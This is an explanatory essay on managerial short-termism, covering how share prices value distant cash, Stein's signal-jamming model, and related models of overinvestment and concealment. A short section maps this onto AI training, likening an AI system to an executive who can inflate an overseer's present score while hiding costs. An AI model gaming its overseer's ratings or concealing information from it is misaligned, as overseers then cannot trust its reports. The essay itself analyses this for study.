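# Share prices as present measures of future value: managerial short-termism and its lessons for AI training

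## What a share price measures and why executives are paid by it

Managerial short-termism means raising a company's near-term results through actions that lose more in long-run value than they gain. The usual example is a chief executive who cancels a promising research project to lift this year's profit. Since at least the 1980s, economists have argued over whether tying executives' pay to the share price cures the problem or makes it worse. The argument depends on what a share price measures. Investors set the price today, but most of it reflects cash they expect the company to generate many years from now.

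A share is a fraction of the ownership of a company. It entitles its holder to part of any cash the company pays its owners, usually as dividends, and the holder can sell it at the market price.

### From future cash to a price today

Cash that arrives later is worth less than cash in hand, because the holder could have invested the money in the meantime and because the later payment may never come. Investors therefore discount it. If they require a return of r a year on money at this level of risk, a payment of D dollars due in t years is worth D/(1 + r)^t dollars now. The *fundamental value* of a share is the sum of all its future payments, D₁ next year, D₂ the year after and so on, each discounted in this way:

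V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

A shareholder who plans to sell next year still has reason to care about dividends thirty years away, because they affect the price the next buyer will pay. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the standard explanation. Today's price equals next year's dividend plus next year's price, both discounted to the present. Next year's price depends in the same way on the dividend and price of the year after. If this step is repeated forever, today's price equals the discounted value of all future dividends, provided there is no bubble in which people buy purely because they expect to resell for more.

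The infinite sum has a short form when dividends grow at a constant rate g that is lower than r. The price is then

P = D/(r − g),

where D is next year's dividend. OpenStax's *11.2 Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*, a chapter of a finance textbook, sets an exercise with a company that pays $5 this year, dividends that grow at 4 percent, and investors who require 8 percent. Next year's dividend is $5.20, so the share is worth 5.20/0.04, or $130.

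The same formula gives the part of that $130 that lies far off. In year N the share will be worth (1 + g)^N times as much as today, because the next dividend will have grown by that factor. To bring this future price back to the present, divide by (1 + r)^N. So the fraction of today's value due after year N is

((1 + g)/(1 + r))^N.

With r at 8 percent, g at 4 percent and N at ten, this comes to 0.686. About 69 percent of the value, or $89 of the $130, comes from dividends more than ten years away, and half comes from dividends more than 18 years away. Small changes in investors' expectations about the distant future therefore move the price a lot. If they come to expect growth of 5 percent instead of 4, the share is worth $175; if they expect 3 percent, it is worth $103.

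Actual share prices seem to depend even more on distant dividends than the textbook company's does. In the example, next year's dividend makes up 3.7 percent of the price. Li and Wang (2023), in *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market*, used the prices of claims on a single year's dividends to estimate the same proportion for the whole US market. It was 0.57 percent in March 2000, at the top of the internet boom, and a little over 2.2 percent in March 2009, at the bottom of the financial crisis. Dividend futures, which are contracts on a given year's dividends, also support this. CME Group, the exchange operator that lists them, added up about ten years of these contracts in January 2024 and got 641 index points of dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies that then stood at 4,905. That is 13 percent of the index, before any discounting.

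The 13 percent may be too low, because companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, which the futures leave out. The futures may also be too cheap. CME Group's *The Growing Divide Between Equity Indices and Dividend Futures* raises that possibility for 2026, after a decade in which the index rose 275 percent and the dividends priced into the futures rose only 76 percent. Neither problem looks large enough for the next few years' payouts to account for most of a share's price.

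Forecasters know little about the years that matter most. Li and Wang found that forecasts accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the market's earnings growth over the coming year. Their best model accounted for 8 percent of the variation in growth the year after that.

### What an efficient market is

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* attributes this to competition among traders. Traders who find a sign of high future value that is not yet in the price buy the share, which pushes the price up until they can gain nothing more from the sign.

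Fama distinguished three forms of the theory, which differ in what counts as "available" information. The weak form covers only past prices. The semi-strong form covers everything public, such as earnings announcements, and the strong form also includes what a few insiders know. In 1970 he saw no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong one. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called the extreme version "surely false" because it costs money to gather information and trade on it. He also accepted that corporate insiders have private information that prices do not fully reflect.

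Gilson and Kraakman, two law professors, argue that a share price reflects a fact faster when more traders know it. The price reflects common knowledge immediately, and public facts that only professionals follow almost as fast. It reflects inside information more slowly, as outsiders notice unusual trading and guess the reason.

Evidence that investors use public information well is therefore not evidence that the share price reflects everything the manager knows. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) gives the example of a company that spends more on serving its clients. The loyalty this earns will raise profits for years, but outsiders see only higher operating costs. Now suppose an executive quietly cuts client service instead. Profit rises this quarter, and clients leave over the next three years. Investors who see the profit but not the cut may price the share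 as well as public information allows and still price it too high.

The claim that share prices reflect public information is weaker than the claim that they equal fundamental value. Prices react quickly to news, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats as well established. But the Academy also credits Robert Shiller, a 2013 laureate, with showing that share prices swing too much in the short run and that the overall market is fairly predictable over a few years, tending to fall after prices have been high relative to earnings. It is hard to tell whether these patterns come from investor error or from rational changes in the return investors require, because any test of whether prices are right has to assume a model of the right price. Fama thought this obstacle would probably never go away.

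### Earnings, share grants and vesting

Investors cannot observe future cash, so they rely on reported earnings, the profit a company declares for a quarter or a year. Earnings differ from cash received. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer will pay in March, the sale counts towards December's earnings, less an estimate of the amount such customers will never pay. *Accruals* are the part of earnings that comes from such timing and estimates. They usually make earnings a better guide to the business than its bank balance, but they also leave room for judgement, and an optimistic estimate raises this year's earnings without bringing in any cash.

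Accounting rules treat some kinds of investment differently from others. A company that builds a $100 million factory with a life of 20 years can deduct the cost from earnings at $5 million a year. If it spends the $100 million on research, US accounting rules generally require it to deduct all of it at once, even when the resulting drug will sell for 20 years. Companies report research spending separately, so investors can see it and allow for it. Spending on advertising, training and client service is harder for investors to identify. Stein argues that no accounting convention can solve this completely, because nobody can draw a sharp line between running costs and investment, and some kinds of long-term spending will reduce any measure of current profit.

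Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of each company's earnings. The average of these forecasts usually serves as the *earnings target*, the figure investors expect the company to reach. Companies influence this target through the guidance they give about the coming months. Li and Wang suggest that such guidance is one reason one-year forecasts are so accurate.

Executives receive much of their pay in shares and options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. If the fixed price is $130, the holder gains $20 if the share reaches $150 and nothing if it falls to $120. Companies seldom let executives sell right away. A grant of 40,000 shares might *vest* in four yearly parts, meaning the executive gains the right to sell 10,000 shares on each anniversary. She can then sell those shares at the market price, and once she has,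 a later fall in the price costs her nothing on them.

### The case for paying by share price

The best-known advocate of such pay was the economist Michael Jensen. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025), a sympathetic survey, describes how he started from the premise that managers and shareholders want different things. Managers who control a large flow of cash may spend it on growth for its own sake. Jensen's main example was the oil companies, which earned far more from high oil prices than they could usefully invest in oil, and bought unrelated businesses they had no particular skill in running.

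Jensen and Kevin Murphy calculated in 1990 that a chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. At that rate, an acquisition that destroyed $100 million of shareholders' wealth cost the executive who ordered it about $325,000, a loss he might well accept in order to run a bigger company. Jensen and Murphy wanted executives to bear much more of the risk.

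Bonuses tied to profit would reward an executive for cancelling research, since that raises current profit. Waiting for the research to pay off is impractical because the executive may have retired by then. Paying the executive according to the share price avoids both problems. If investors hear of a new laboratory and judge that it will earn more than it costs, the price rises, and the executive is rewarded today for cash that will arrive in fifteen years.

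On this view, short-termism comes from managers caring too little about the share price. Jensen wrote in 1986, in a passage that Stein quotes, that myopia (the usual term for short-termism in finance papers) sometimes occurs when managers own little stock and their pay rewards accounting earnings over the value of the firm, and also when they "do not understand the forces that determine stock values". He made the argument again in nearly the same words in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*. There he also distinguished between short-sighted managers and short-sighted markets, which he thought people confused. He admitted that there was little formal evidence of short-sighted management, though he believed it occurred.

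Jensen thought the evidence clearly showed that markets value future earnings. Investors bought shares in new companies with hardly any earnings, such as the biotechnology firm Genentech. A 1985 study by McConnell and Muscarella found that share prices rose when companies announced more investment and fell when they announced less, except in the oil industry. The exception fits Jensen's account of the oil companies. Economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, studied 324 firms and found that share prices also rose when firms announced higher research spending.

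This is good evidence that investors don't ignore the future. It is weaker evidence about managers, because it mostly concerns investments that companies have announced, and companies don't announce cuts in client service. Stein replied with a model in which even an efficient market makes managers short-sighted, and more so the more they care about the current price. According to Stulz, Jensen himself later argued, in a 2005 paper, that managers of an overvalued company have reason to keep the price up by methods that destroy value in the long run, such as manipulating earnings to meet analysts' expectations.

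### What counts as short-termism

By the definition at the start, a spending cut is short-termism only if it reduces the company's long-run value. An executive might cancel a project that costs $10 million this year and would bring in future cash with a present value of $14 million. Cancelling it raises this year's profit by $10 million but makes the company $4 million poorer, so it is short-termism. If the future cash were worth only $7 million, the same decision would raise this year's profit by the same amount and leave the company $3 million better off. That would be good management, and the kind of cut Jensen hoped shareholder pressure would bring about. He had large cases in mind, such as General Motors, which by his estimate spent $100 billion more on research and capital investment over the 1980s than it gained in market value.

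*Corporate Short-Termism*, by Wiersema, Koo and colleagues, defines the term similarly, as a managerial preference for the short term that undermines the firm's long-term interests. It adds that researchers disagree about the causes and effects of short-termism because it is hard to measure. This year's accounts look the same whether the cancelled project was worth $14 million or $7 million. A fall in investment alone doesn't show whether managers cut only waste or good projects too. When the economist Steven Kaplan found that companies cut both costs and investment after a leveraged buyout (a purchase financed mostly with debt), Jensen's followers could say the cuts ended waste, and Stein could answer that some good projects had probably gone as well.

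### The same arrangement in AI training

Developers who train AI systems also have to reward behaviour today for results that come later. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the system tries out actions and receives a number, the *reward*, for how well it did. Training then makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. The *overseer* is the person, model or procedure that scores the actions. When the real outcome is too far off to wait for, as with a plan for a two-year engineering project, the overseer can rate the plan now by how well it seems likely to turn out. A *value estimate* is an estimate, made now, of the total reward that will follow from a given situation, such as a chess program's rating of a position long before the game is over. *Present score* is the broader term for any number given now to summarise results still to come, including a share price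 or a judge's rating of a plan. In the comparison, the AI system corresponds to the executive and the overseer to the investors, who may know less about the plan than the one who proposed it.

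## Theory: how a rational market can still make managers short-sighted

Jensen's case for tying managers' pay to the share price assumes that managers cannot keep fooling investors. If cutting a good investment only lowers the price, a manager who cares about the price has no reason to cut it. Stein's 1989 model also assumes that investors are not fooled. They know how much managers inflate earnings and allow for it, but the managers still turn down projects that would have made shareholders richer.

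### The model

Stein starts from a company's *natural earnings*, the profit it would report if the manager never sacrificed good investments to raise it. Natural earnings have a permanent part, z, and a transitory part, v. The permanent part changes by a random amount each year, and each change persists, as when a company wins a lasting share of a market. The transitory part lasts a single year, like the extra sales from a cold winter. Neither the manager nor investors can see the two parts separately.

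The manager can add b dollars to this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's. No bank is involved: he cuts client service, say, and next year's earnings fall by an amount c(b). The earnings that investors see in year t are therefore

eₜ = zₜ + vₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁).

The first dollar the manager borrows costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return shareholders require, so it does them no harm. Each further dollar costs more because he gives up the least profitable projects first and then better ones. Shareholders are therefore best off when he borrows nothing (b = 0).

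The cost of the last dollar borrowed is c′(b), the slope of c. If c′(b) is 1.20, the manager is turning down projects that return up to 20 percent. So c′(b) − 1 is his *hurdle rate*, the lowest expected return at which he will accept a project. An efficient manager's hurdle rate is r.

Investors see e but not b, so the model doesn't apply to investment in factories, which outsiders can count. It does apply to client service and to Stein's other example, pricing. A company whose customers find it costly to switch suppliers can invest in market share by charging less for a while. A short-sighted manager will charge too much, and outsiders who don't know the exact state of demand can't tell that he is doing so.

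The company pays out each year's earnings as a dividend. The manager then sells a fraction π of his shares at the market price P and keeps the rest indefinitely. (Here π is only a label for the fraction, not 3.14.) Stein allows other readings of π, such as the chance of a takeover that would force the manager to sell, or the company's need to raise money by issuing shares. For each share he starts with, the manager wants to maximise

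eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r).

Stein can leave out earnings after next year, because this year's borrowing doesn't affect them.

### What a dollar of earnings does to the price

To value the company, investors have to estimate the permanent part of its earnings. Their best forecast is a weighted average of this year's natural earnings and those of all past years. The weight on this year's figure is α₀, and it depends on k, the variance of the yearly changes in the permanent part divided by the variance of the transitory part:

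α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2.

When most of the variation is transitory, one good year is weak evidence about future years, so α₀ is close to zero. For example, α₀ is 0.2 when k = 0.05. As permanent changes come to dominate, old figures go out of date faster and α₀ approaches one, reaching 0.8 when k = 3.2. When k = 0.5, α₀ is exactly 0.5, and earlier years get weights of a quarter, an eighth and so on.

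Stein took the formula from Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*. In Holmström's model, workers' wages depend on how able they seem, and workers can influence that impression through actions nobody observes. Heinsalu (2018) fixed some mathematical errors in the model in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* and found that its results stay qualitatively the same.

One more dollar of reported earnings raises the forecast for every future year by α₀ dollars. A payment of α₀ dollars a year forever is worth α₀/r today. If r is 10 percent and α₀ is 0.5, the company's market value rises by $5 for each extra dollar it reports, on top of the dollar it pays out.

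### The manager's choice

For each share he starts with, borrowing one more dollar gives the manager a dollar of dividend and π·α₀/r from the higher price of the shares he sells. It costs him c′(b) next year on the fraction 1 − π that he has kept, discounted by 1 + r. He goes on borrowing until the gain equals the cost:

1 + π·α₀/r = (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r).

Rearranged, this is Stein's equilibrium condition:

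c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + π·α₀/r].

If π is zero, c′(b) equals 1 + r and the manager invests efficiently. With r at 10 percent and α₀ at 0.5, selling 2 percent of his shares raises his hurdle rate from 10 percent to about 23.5 percent, and selling 10 percent raises it to 83 percent.

Suppose a manager owns 1 percent of a company and is about to sell 2 percent of that holding. A client-service programme would cost $1 million this year and bring in $1.2 million next year. If he cancels it, his dividend rises by $10,000. Investors raise their forecast by $500,000 a year, the company's market value rises by $5 million, and the shares he sells bring him an extra $1,000. Next year he loses $11,760 on the shares he kept, a loss worth $10,691 today. Overall, he gains $309 and the company loses about $91,000 of value.

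The formula combines two effects. First, the manager bears only part of the later cost because he has sold some of his shares by the time it arrives. The factor (1 + r)/(1 − π) captures this effect, which alone would give hurdle rates of 12.2 percent at π = 0.02 and 22.2 percent at π = 0.10. Second, raising current earnings raises investors' forecast of future earnings. The factor 1 + π·α₀/r captures this effect, and multiplying it by 1 + r alone would give hurdle rates of 21 and 65 percent. The second effect is larger in this example because investors treat half of any rise in earnings as permanent.

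### Why the waste continues when nobody is fooled

Investors can work out the manager's incentives as well as he can. Suppose that at π = 0.02 he borrows $10 million a year from the next year's earnings, and that the cost of each further dollar rises steadily from $1.10 to $1.235. The next year's earnings then fall by $11.67 million. Once he does this every year, each year's reported earnings include $10 million of new borrowing but lose $11.67 million to the previous year's borrowing, so they are $1.67 million lower than natural earnings. Investors add the $1.67 million back and value the company correctly.

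The manager would still lose by stopping. If he borrows nothing one year, earnings come in $10 million below what investors expected. Investors can't tell whether he stopped borrowing or the business did badly, so they cut their forecast of annual earnings by $5 million, and the company's value falls by $50 million just before he sells. Promising to stop wouldn't help, because the equilibrium condition doesn't include the amount investors expect him to borrow. He would gain just as much from borrowing if they believed his promise.

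Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Shareholders gained $10 million in the first year of borrowing and have lost $1.67 million every year since. Discounted at 10 percent, the net loss is $6.7 million, and investors have learned nothing about the company from the borrowing.

Economists call this *signal-jamming*, which means distorting a signal that others use to judge you, even when they expect the distortion and allow for it. The term comes from *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986). In their model, a new company uses its current profit to judge whether to stay in a market, and an established rival acts to distort that signal.

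### Why the borrowing has to be hidden

If investors could see b, they would remove it from this year's earnings before making their forecast and subtract the coming cost from next year's. Each dollar borrowed would then lower the price by c′(b)/(1 + r), so the manager would bear the full cost on the shares he sells as well as on those he keeps. Whatever fraction he sells, the condition would become the efficient one, c′(b) = 1 + r. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* describes the same benchmark from the traders' side, noting that in a perfect market even someone who holds a share very briefly gains from a company's long-term investment, because the price rises before the investment pays off.

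Whether investors can see managers cutting investment was already in dispute before Stein wrote. In *Institutional Ownership, Tender Offers, and Long-Term Investments* (1985), the study of 324 firms, Securities and Exchange Commission economists Jarrell, Lehn and Marr granted that managers may sometimes inflate earnings in ways that are costly for investors to monitor. But they argued that cutting profitable investment was "too visible" to work, especially against large professional investors. This is a good objection for research budgets, and Stein agreed that managers are least likely to sacrifice the spending that accounts show most clearly. The objection is much weaker for client service or pricing. The model's practical importance therefore depends on how much of a company's investment outsiders can't see, which can't be determined from the model itself.

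### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

The 83 percent hurdle rate depends heavily on the assumption that the manager sells some shares now and holds the rest forever. Stein noted in a footnote that this is slightly inconsistent, since the manager will sell again next year, but said it only simplified the exposition. Short-termism does occur with or without this assumption, but the assumption changes how much of it there is.

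Suppose the manager sells a fraction π of his remaining shares every year. An unexpected dollar of earnings now helps him in the same way whenever it arrives, by raising both the dividend and the price of the shares he sells that year, and a missing dollar hurts him by lowering both. Next year he will own only 1 − π times as many shares, and he discounts next year's money by 1 + r, so he borrows until c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π). The forecast term cancels because next year's shortfall lowers the price while he still has shares to sell.

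The delay before a project pays off also matters. In Stein's model, the borrowing falls due after one year. A manager who sells once will accept a hidden project only if its present value is at least $1.12 per dollar spent (at π = 0.02) or $1.67 (at π = 0.10), however long the project takes to pay off. Spread over ten years, this requirement adds only a little to the yearly return he demands. A manager who sells every year adds the same amount to the yearly return whatever the delay.

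| Hurdle rate, with r = 10% and α₀ = 0.5 | Project pays off after 1 year | Project pays off after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sells 2% of his shares once | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| Sells 10% once | 83.3% | 15.8% |
| Sells 2% every year | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sells 10% every year | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The one-off formula applies to an executive with one large sale ahead and predicts a burst of cuts to projects that would have paid off soon. A takeover threat that recurs every year works like repeated sales, so the distortion is milder for quick projects but grows with the delay. The hurdle rate is above 10 percent in all four rows, and this is the part of Stein's result that still holds.

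Investors in the model also have only earnings to judge a company by. Real investors can talk to customers and former employees, and the more they learn, the less they need to rely on one year's profit. Stein cited a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. He suggested that Japanese managers faced less risk of a hostile takeover and that their banks, often part of the same industrial group, knew the business better. Both explanations fit the model, but the survey didn't measure hidden investment.

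### Good news about announced investment

The main evidence against Stein was that share prices rise when companies announce more investment. McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, measured this reaction in 658 capital budget announcements from 1975 to 1981. Over two days, industrial companies' shares returned an average of 1.21 percent when the budget rose and lost 1.52 percent when it fell, compared with a return of 0.19 percent in an ordinary two-day period.

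Investors did not reward all spending. Regulated utilities' shares showed no significant reaction, which makes sense if regulators set prices so that new investment earns only the return shareholders require. Larger budgets for exploration and development were followed by a loss of 0.55 percent. Shenoy and Vafeas, in *An empirical investigation of capital expenditure announcements*, later confirmed that prices tend to move in the same direction as the announced change in spending. For research projects, Jarrell and colleagues found a gain of 0.80 percent above the market over two days, across 62 announcements. They inferred that managers cannot fend off a takeover by boosting earnings at the expense of good long-term projects.

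Stein replied that the inference doesn't follow. Investors who hear about a new project know that it has passed the manager's hurdle, and a higher hurdle makes the news better. Suppose the one-year projects available to a company have returns spread evenly between 0 and 50 percent. An efficient manager accepts everything above 10 percent, so his projects return 30 percent on average, and a $10 million project adds about $1.8 million to the company's value. A manager with a hurdle of 23.5 percent accepts projects that return about 37 percent on average, so a $10 million project adds about $2.4 million. Investors react better to the second manager's announcements because he rejects projects returning between 10 and 23.5 percent, even though those would also have added value.

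The announcement studies can't show whether Jensen or Stein is right, because both expect prices to rise. Companies also choose what to announce, and have reason to publicise the plans investors will like. Stein conceded that ordinary accounting data can't refute many important kinds of short-termism, which also makes his theory hard to confirm. A better test would need something that changes how many shares managers are about to sell without changing the projects open to them.

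### High prices for companies that lose money

Jensen also cited as evidence highly priced young companies with hardly any earnings. Such companies are now common on the stock market. Ritter (2026) reports in *Initial Public Offerings* that 53 percent of the companies that first sold shares to the public in the United States in 2025 had negative earnings, compared with 19 percent in the 1980s. Only two of the 11 life-science companies that went public in 2025 were profitable.

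These prices are consistent with Stein's model. If a company's future depends on a drug it hasn't finished developing, this year's loss is a poor guide to later profits, so α₀ is close to zero and the manager gains almost nothing by trimming the loss. A mature company's earnings are much more informative, so its manager is under more pressure. A money manager told Stein of a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Young companies aren't immune, though, because their investors have to rely on other signals, perhaps early trial results or the number of users, and a manager can jam those too.

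The same reasoning implies that a company might protect long-term projects by keeping them out of its own earnings. Stein's example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that had put more than $28 million into over a dozen young technology companies by the end of 1984. Their profits and losses did not appear in Analog's income statement until 1985, when a change in accounting standards forced it to include their expenses. Analog's new investment in such companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing quickly. The model would predict this drop if investors had lumped the new expenses in with Analog's other expenses. But Analog reported them on a separate line, where investors could have allowed for them, and this is only one company, which may have had other reasons to invest less.

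Stein can less easily use a low α₀ to explain high prices for large, established companies. According to Columbia University's *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture* (2019), Roe pointed out that the most valuable American companies were Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Facebook, and he considered them all very future-oriented. Their success is evidence that the stock market doesn't prevent long-term investment. It is weaker evidence about the typical company, since a list of the most valuable companies leaves out any that stayed small because their managers cut too much.

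*Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented* (Kaplan, 2017) applies the argument to the whole market. If companies were neglecting the future, investors should expect slow growth and pay low prices relative to earnings. Instead, a standard ratio of prices to past earnings stood at 28.7, against a historical median of 16.1. But in Stein's model, price divided by expected earnings is 1/r no matter how much managers borrow, because steady borrowing lowers both in the same proportion. The high ratio is therefore evidence against the claim that short-termism slows growth, but Stein's model doesn't make that claim. Falling interest rates may also explain much of the rise, although Kaplan cites evidence that ratios have usually been lower when rates were very low.

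His evidence from venture capital is harder to reconcile with Stein's theory. If public companies leave many good projects undone, funds that back new companies should make extraordinary profits by taking them up. Funds raised between 2003 and 2008 did only modestly better than the S&P 500, and those raised between 2009 and 2013 left their investors about 20 percent better off than the index would have. These returns make it unlikely that public companies are passing over many inventions that a new company could exploit, but they don't show how much public companies skimp on things only they can provide, such as better service for their existing clients.

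## Theory: mispriced shares, visible investment and investors with short horizons

In Stein's model, managers cut good investment even though investors price the company correctly given the earnings they see. Other economists have built models in which investors see more or shares are mispriced, and in several of these models a manager who cares about the share price invests too much.

### Spending that investors can see

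*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* compares two companies that could each spend $100 million on research and earn $300 million from it. Company A's investors understand the research as well as its managers do, so its market value rises by $200 million at once. Company B's investors see only that earnings have fallen by $100 million, so its share price may fall.

Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, considered a case between these two, in which investors see how much the company spends but can't tell how productive the spending is. They found that managers with short-term objectives invest too much in this case, and too little when investors can't see the amount, as in Stein's model.

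The overinvestment arises because an excellent laboratory warrants a bigger budget than an ordinary one, so investors take a big budget as a sign of an excellent laboratory. Suppose a research budget of k million dollars produces future cash worth 8√k million at an ordinary laboratory and 12√k million at an excellent one. The company with the ordinary laboratory does best by spending $16 million, which adds $16 million to its value after costs, and the company with the excellent one does best by spending $36 million, which adds $36 million. Each manager gives equal weight to today's share price and long-run value.

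If the excellent company spent $36 million, the ordinary company's manager would copy it. His research would add only $12 million, but investors would price it at $36 million. The average of the two is $24 million, which is better for him than the $16 million he gets by spending the right amount. He stops gaining from copying only when the excellent company spends $64 million. At that budget the excellent company's research adds $32 million, so it gives up $4 million to show that it is excellent. Its shareholders lose that $4 million even though investors price both companies correctly, as they do in Stein's model.

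This theory predicts that the same pressure will lead a manager to spend too little on client service and too much on the research programme he announces. A manager who was simply impatient would cut both. The announcement studies can't distinguish between the two theories, because share prices also rise with the announced budget in this example, even though the last $28 million of spending brings in only $24 million. Managers may also overspend for their own satisfaction, as in Terry's (2022) model, where short-term pressure restrains them.

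### Shares that cost too much

In all these examples investors are right on average. In *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets*, Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006) assumed instead that investors disagree and that some are too optimistic. Pessimists can push a price down by *short selling*, which means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Where short selling is difficult, pessimists can only avoid owning the shares, so the optimists set the price.

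Suppose two groups of investors agree today that a share is worth $100. Next year each group will independently revise its valuation to either $120 or $80, with equal probability. The more optimistic group will then own the shares, so the price will be $80 only if both groups turn pessimistic, a one-in-four chance. Otherwise it will be $120. The expected price is $110, so, ignoring discounting, investors will pay $110 today for a share they all value at $100. The extra $10 is the value of being able to sell later to somebody who is too optimistic.

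Now suppose the manager can switch to a more fashionable project that is worth $5 a share less but that investors will disagree about more, so that next year they will value a share at $135 or $55. The price today rises to $115, so shareholders who sell now gain $5 a share, even though the switch makes the company less valuable.

Shareholders in Stein's model would stop their manager from raising current earnings at the expense of future earnings if they could, but current shareholders in this model may deliberately reward short-term price gains in the manager's contract because they expect to sell their shares. The theory therefore predicts short-term pay where investors disagree and short selling is hard, and less once short selling becomes easier. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested the theory in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* and reported support for it.

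Jensen later compared equity pay at an overvalued company to "throwing gasoline on a fire". Except by luck, the manager of such a company can't produce results good enough to justify its share price, so owning more shares only gives him more reason to prop the price up. A hostile takeover, Jensen's usual remedy for bad management, doesn't help either, because nobody profits by buying a company for more than it is worth and then correcting the price.

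*Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives* (Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi, 2010) showed that a company can become badly overvalued even when its investors are fully rational. In the model, the company's investment opportunities grow quickly until some random date and slowly afterwards. Only the chief executive knows when growth has slowed. Investors see the dividends but not the investment. The chief executive keeps his job as long as dividends keep rising at the old rate. He is paid in shares, which he sells as he receives them.

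In their main numerical example, capital earns 16 percent a year and wears out at 1 percent a year, and opportunities grow by 7 percent a year at first and 1 percent later. A company with $100 million of capital when growth slows earns $16 million a year. It has been reinvesting $8 million a year and paying out the other $8 million. It now needs to reinvest only $2 million, so it should raise its dividend to $14 million. But the increase would show investors that the fast growth is over, and the share price would fall by 28 percent.

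If the executive hides the slowdown, he keeps paying the $8 million dividend and raises it by 7 percent a year. At first he has more cash than he can use, so he stores the excess in projects that earn nothing, to fund later dividends. On these figures the idle capital builds up for about ten years. He then draws it down, and after about 16 years it is gone and he must start giving up good projects to pay the dividend. A little over a year later the company runs out of cash, and the share price falls by 59 percent on average.

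Shareholders may still prefer to pay him in shares. In the model, an executive who works hard makes the fast growth last 15 years on average instead of two, and a fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard.

| Executive's behaviour | Average length of fast growth | Company's value at the start, per dollar of capital | Average price fall when investors learn of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard, hides the slowdown (paid in shares) | 15 years | $2.65 | 59% |
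| Makes little effort, reports the slowdown (fixed wage) | 2 years | $2.12 | 6% |
| Works hard, reports the slowdown (ideal contract) | 15 years | $2.78 | 28% |

Share pay comes within 5 percent of the ideal despite the crash, so a crash caused by concealment doesn't prove that shareholders chose the wrong contract.

Longer vesting does little to discourage concealment in this model. Suppose the executive receives 10,000 shares a year and each grant vests after five years. After his first five years, 10,000 shares vest every year and he sells them at the current price, as he would without the delay. He will lose his unvested shares when the truth comes out, but much of their value comes from the concealment. For the same reason, Benmelech and colleagues warn that an executive who lost a fortune in a crash may still have caused it.

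A company can encourage the executive to be honest by fixing his pay at today's share price and withholding the cash for years, on condition that he hides nothing. In the main example, though, it would have to withhold the cash for about 11.8 years, which they consider unrealistically long. Taking pay back whenever the share price falls would discourage honesty, because honesty also makes the price fall. They recommend combining shares with a cash bonus that rises when the executive reports bad news about growth, much as a generous severance package would. In their calculations, shares should make up less than 40 percent of his total pay at reasonable parameter values.

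The model's weakest assumption is that investors learn about the company only from its dividends. Benmelech and colleagues call this extreme, though they point out that their model also leaves out bad luck, which the executive could use as an excuse. Real investors can see much of a company's capital spending, so it would be hard to hide useless factories for ten years. Useless research or acquisitions might be easier to defend. The model predicts that a company whose growth has secretly slowed will first invest too much, then too little, and then crash, whereas Stein's model predicts steady underinvestment and no crash.

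### More precise earnings

Much of the trouble comes from what investors don't know, but giving them more information can make it worse. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) showed how this can happen. A company can prove *hard* information, such as this quarter's earnings, but not *soft* information, such as the skill of its staff or the satisfaction of its customers. More precise earnings give investors more information in total, but they also increase the weight of hard information relative to soft, and managers respond to that balance.

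In the model, half of all companies are of low quality and always have low earnings. A high-quality company can invest in something intangible, which raises its long-run value but also the chance of low earnings this year. That chance is the square of the fraction of its new capital that it invests this way. Suppose investors expect it to invest half, which gives it a 25 percent chance of low earnings. If they then see low earnings, they will think there is only a 20 percent chance that the company is high-quality (0.25 divided by 1.25). Its manager can reduce the risk of low earnings by investing less, and he gains more from doing so when the company reports earnings more precisely.

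The harm comes from disclosing only the part that is easy to verify. Full disclosure would solve the problem if the company could prove its long-run value. The manager would also invest efficiently if the company disclosed nothing, because a bad year couldn't hurt him.

Companies still have a reason to disclose. An investor who may suddenly need to sell expects to lose money to better-informed traders, so he demands a larger stake in return for his capital. Precise earnings reports reduce his disadvantage and make capital cheaper. A company with poor opportunities therefore reports precisely because it has little investment to protect, and a company with excellent opportunities does the same because its manager will invest anyway. Only companies with middling opportunities do better by reporting less precisely. A simple extension of Stein's model would instead predict that companies disclose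 less as their opportunities improve.

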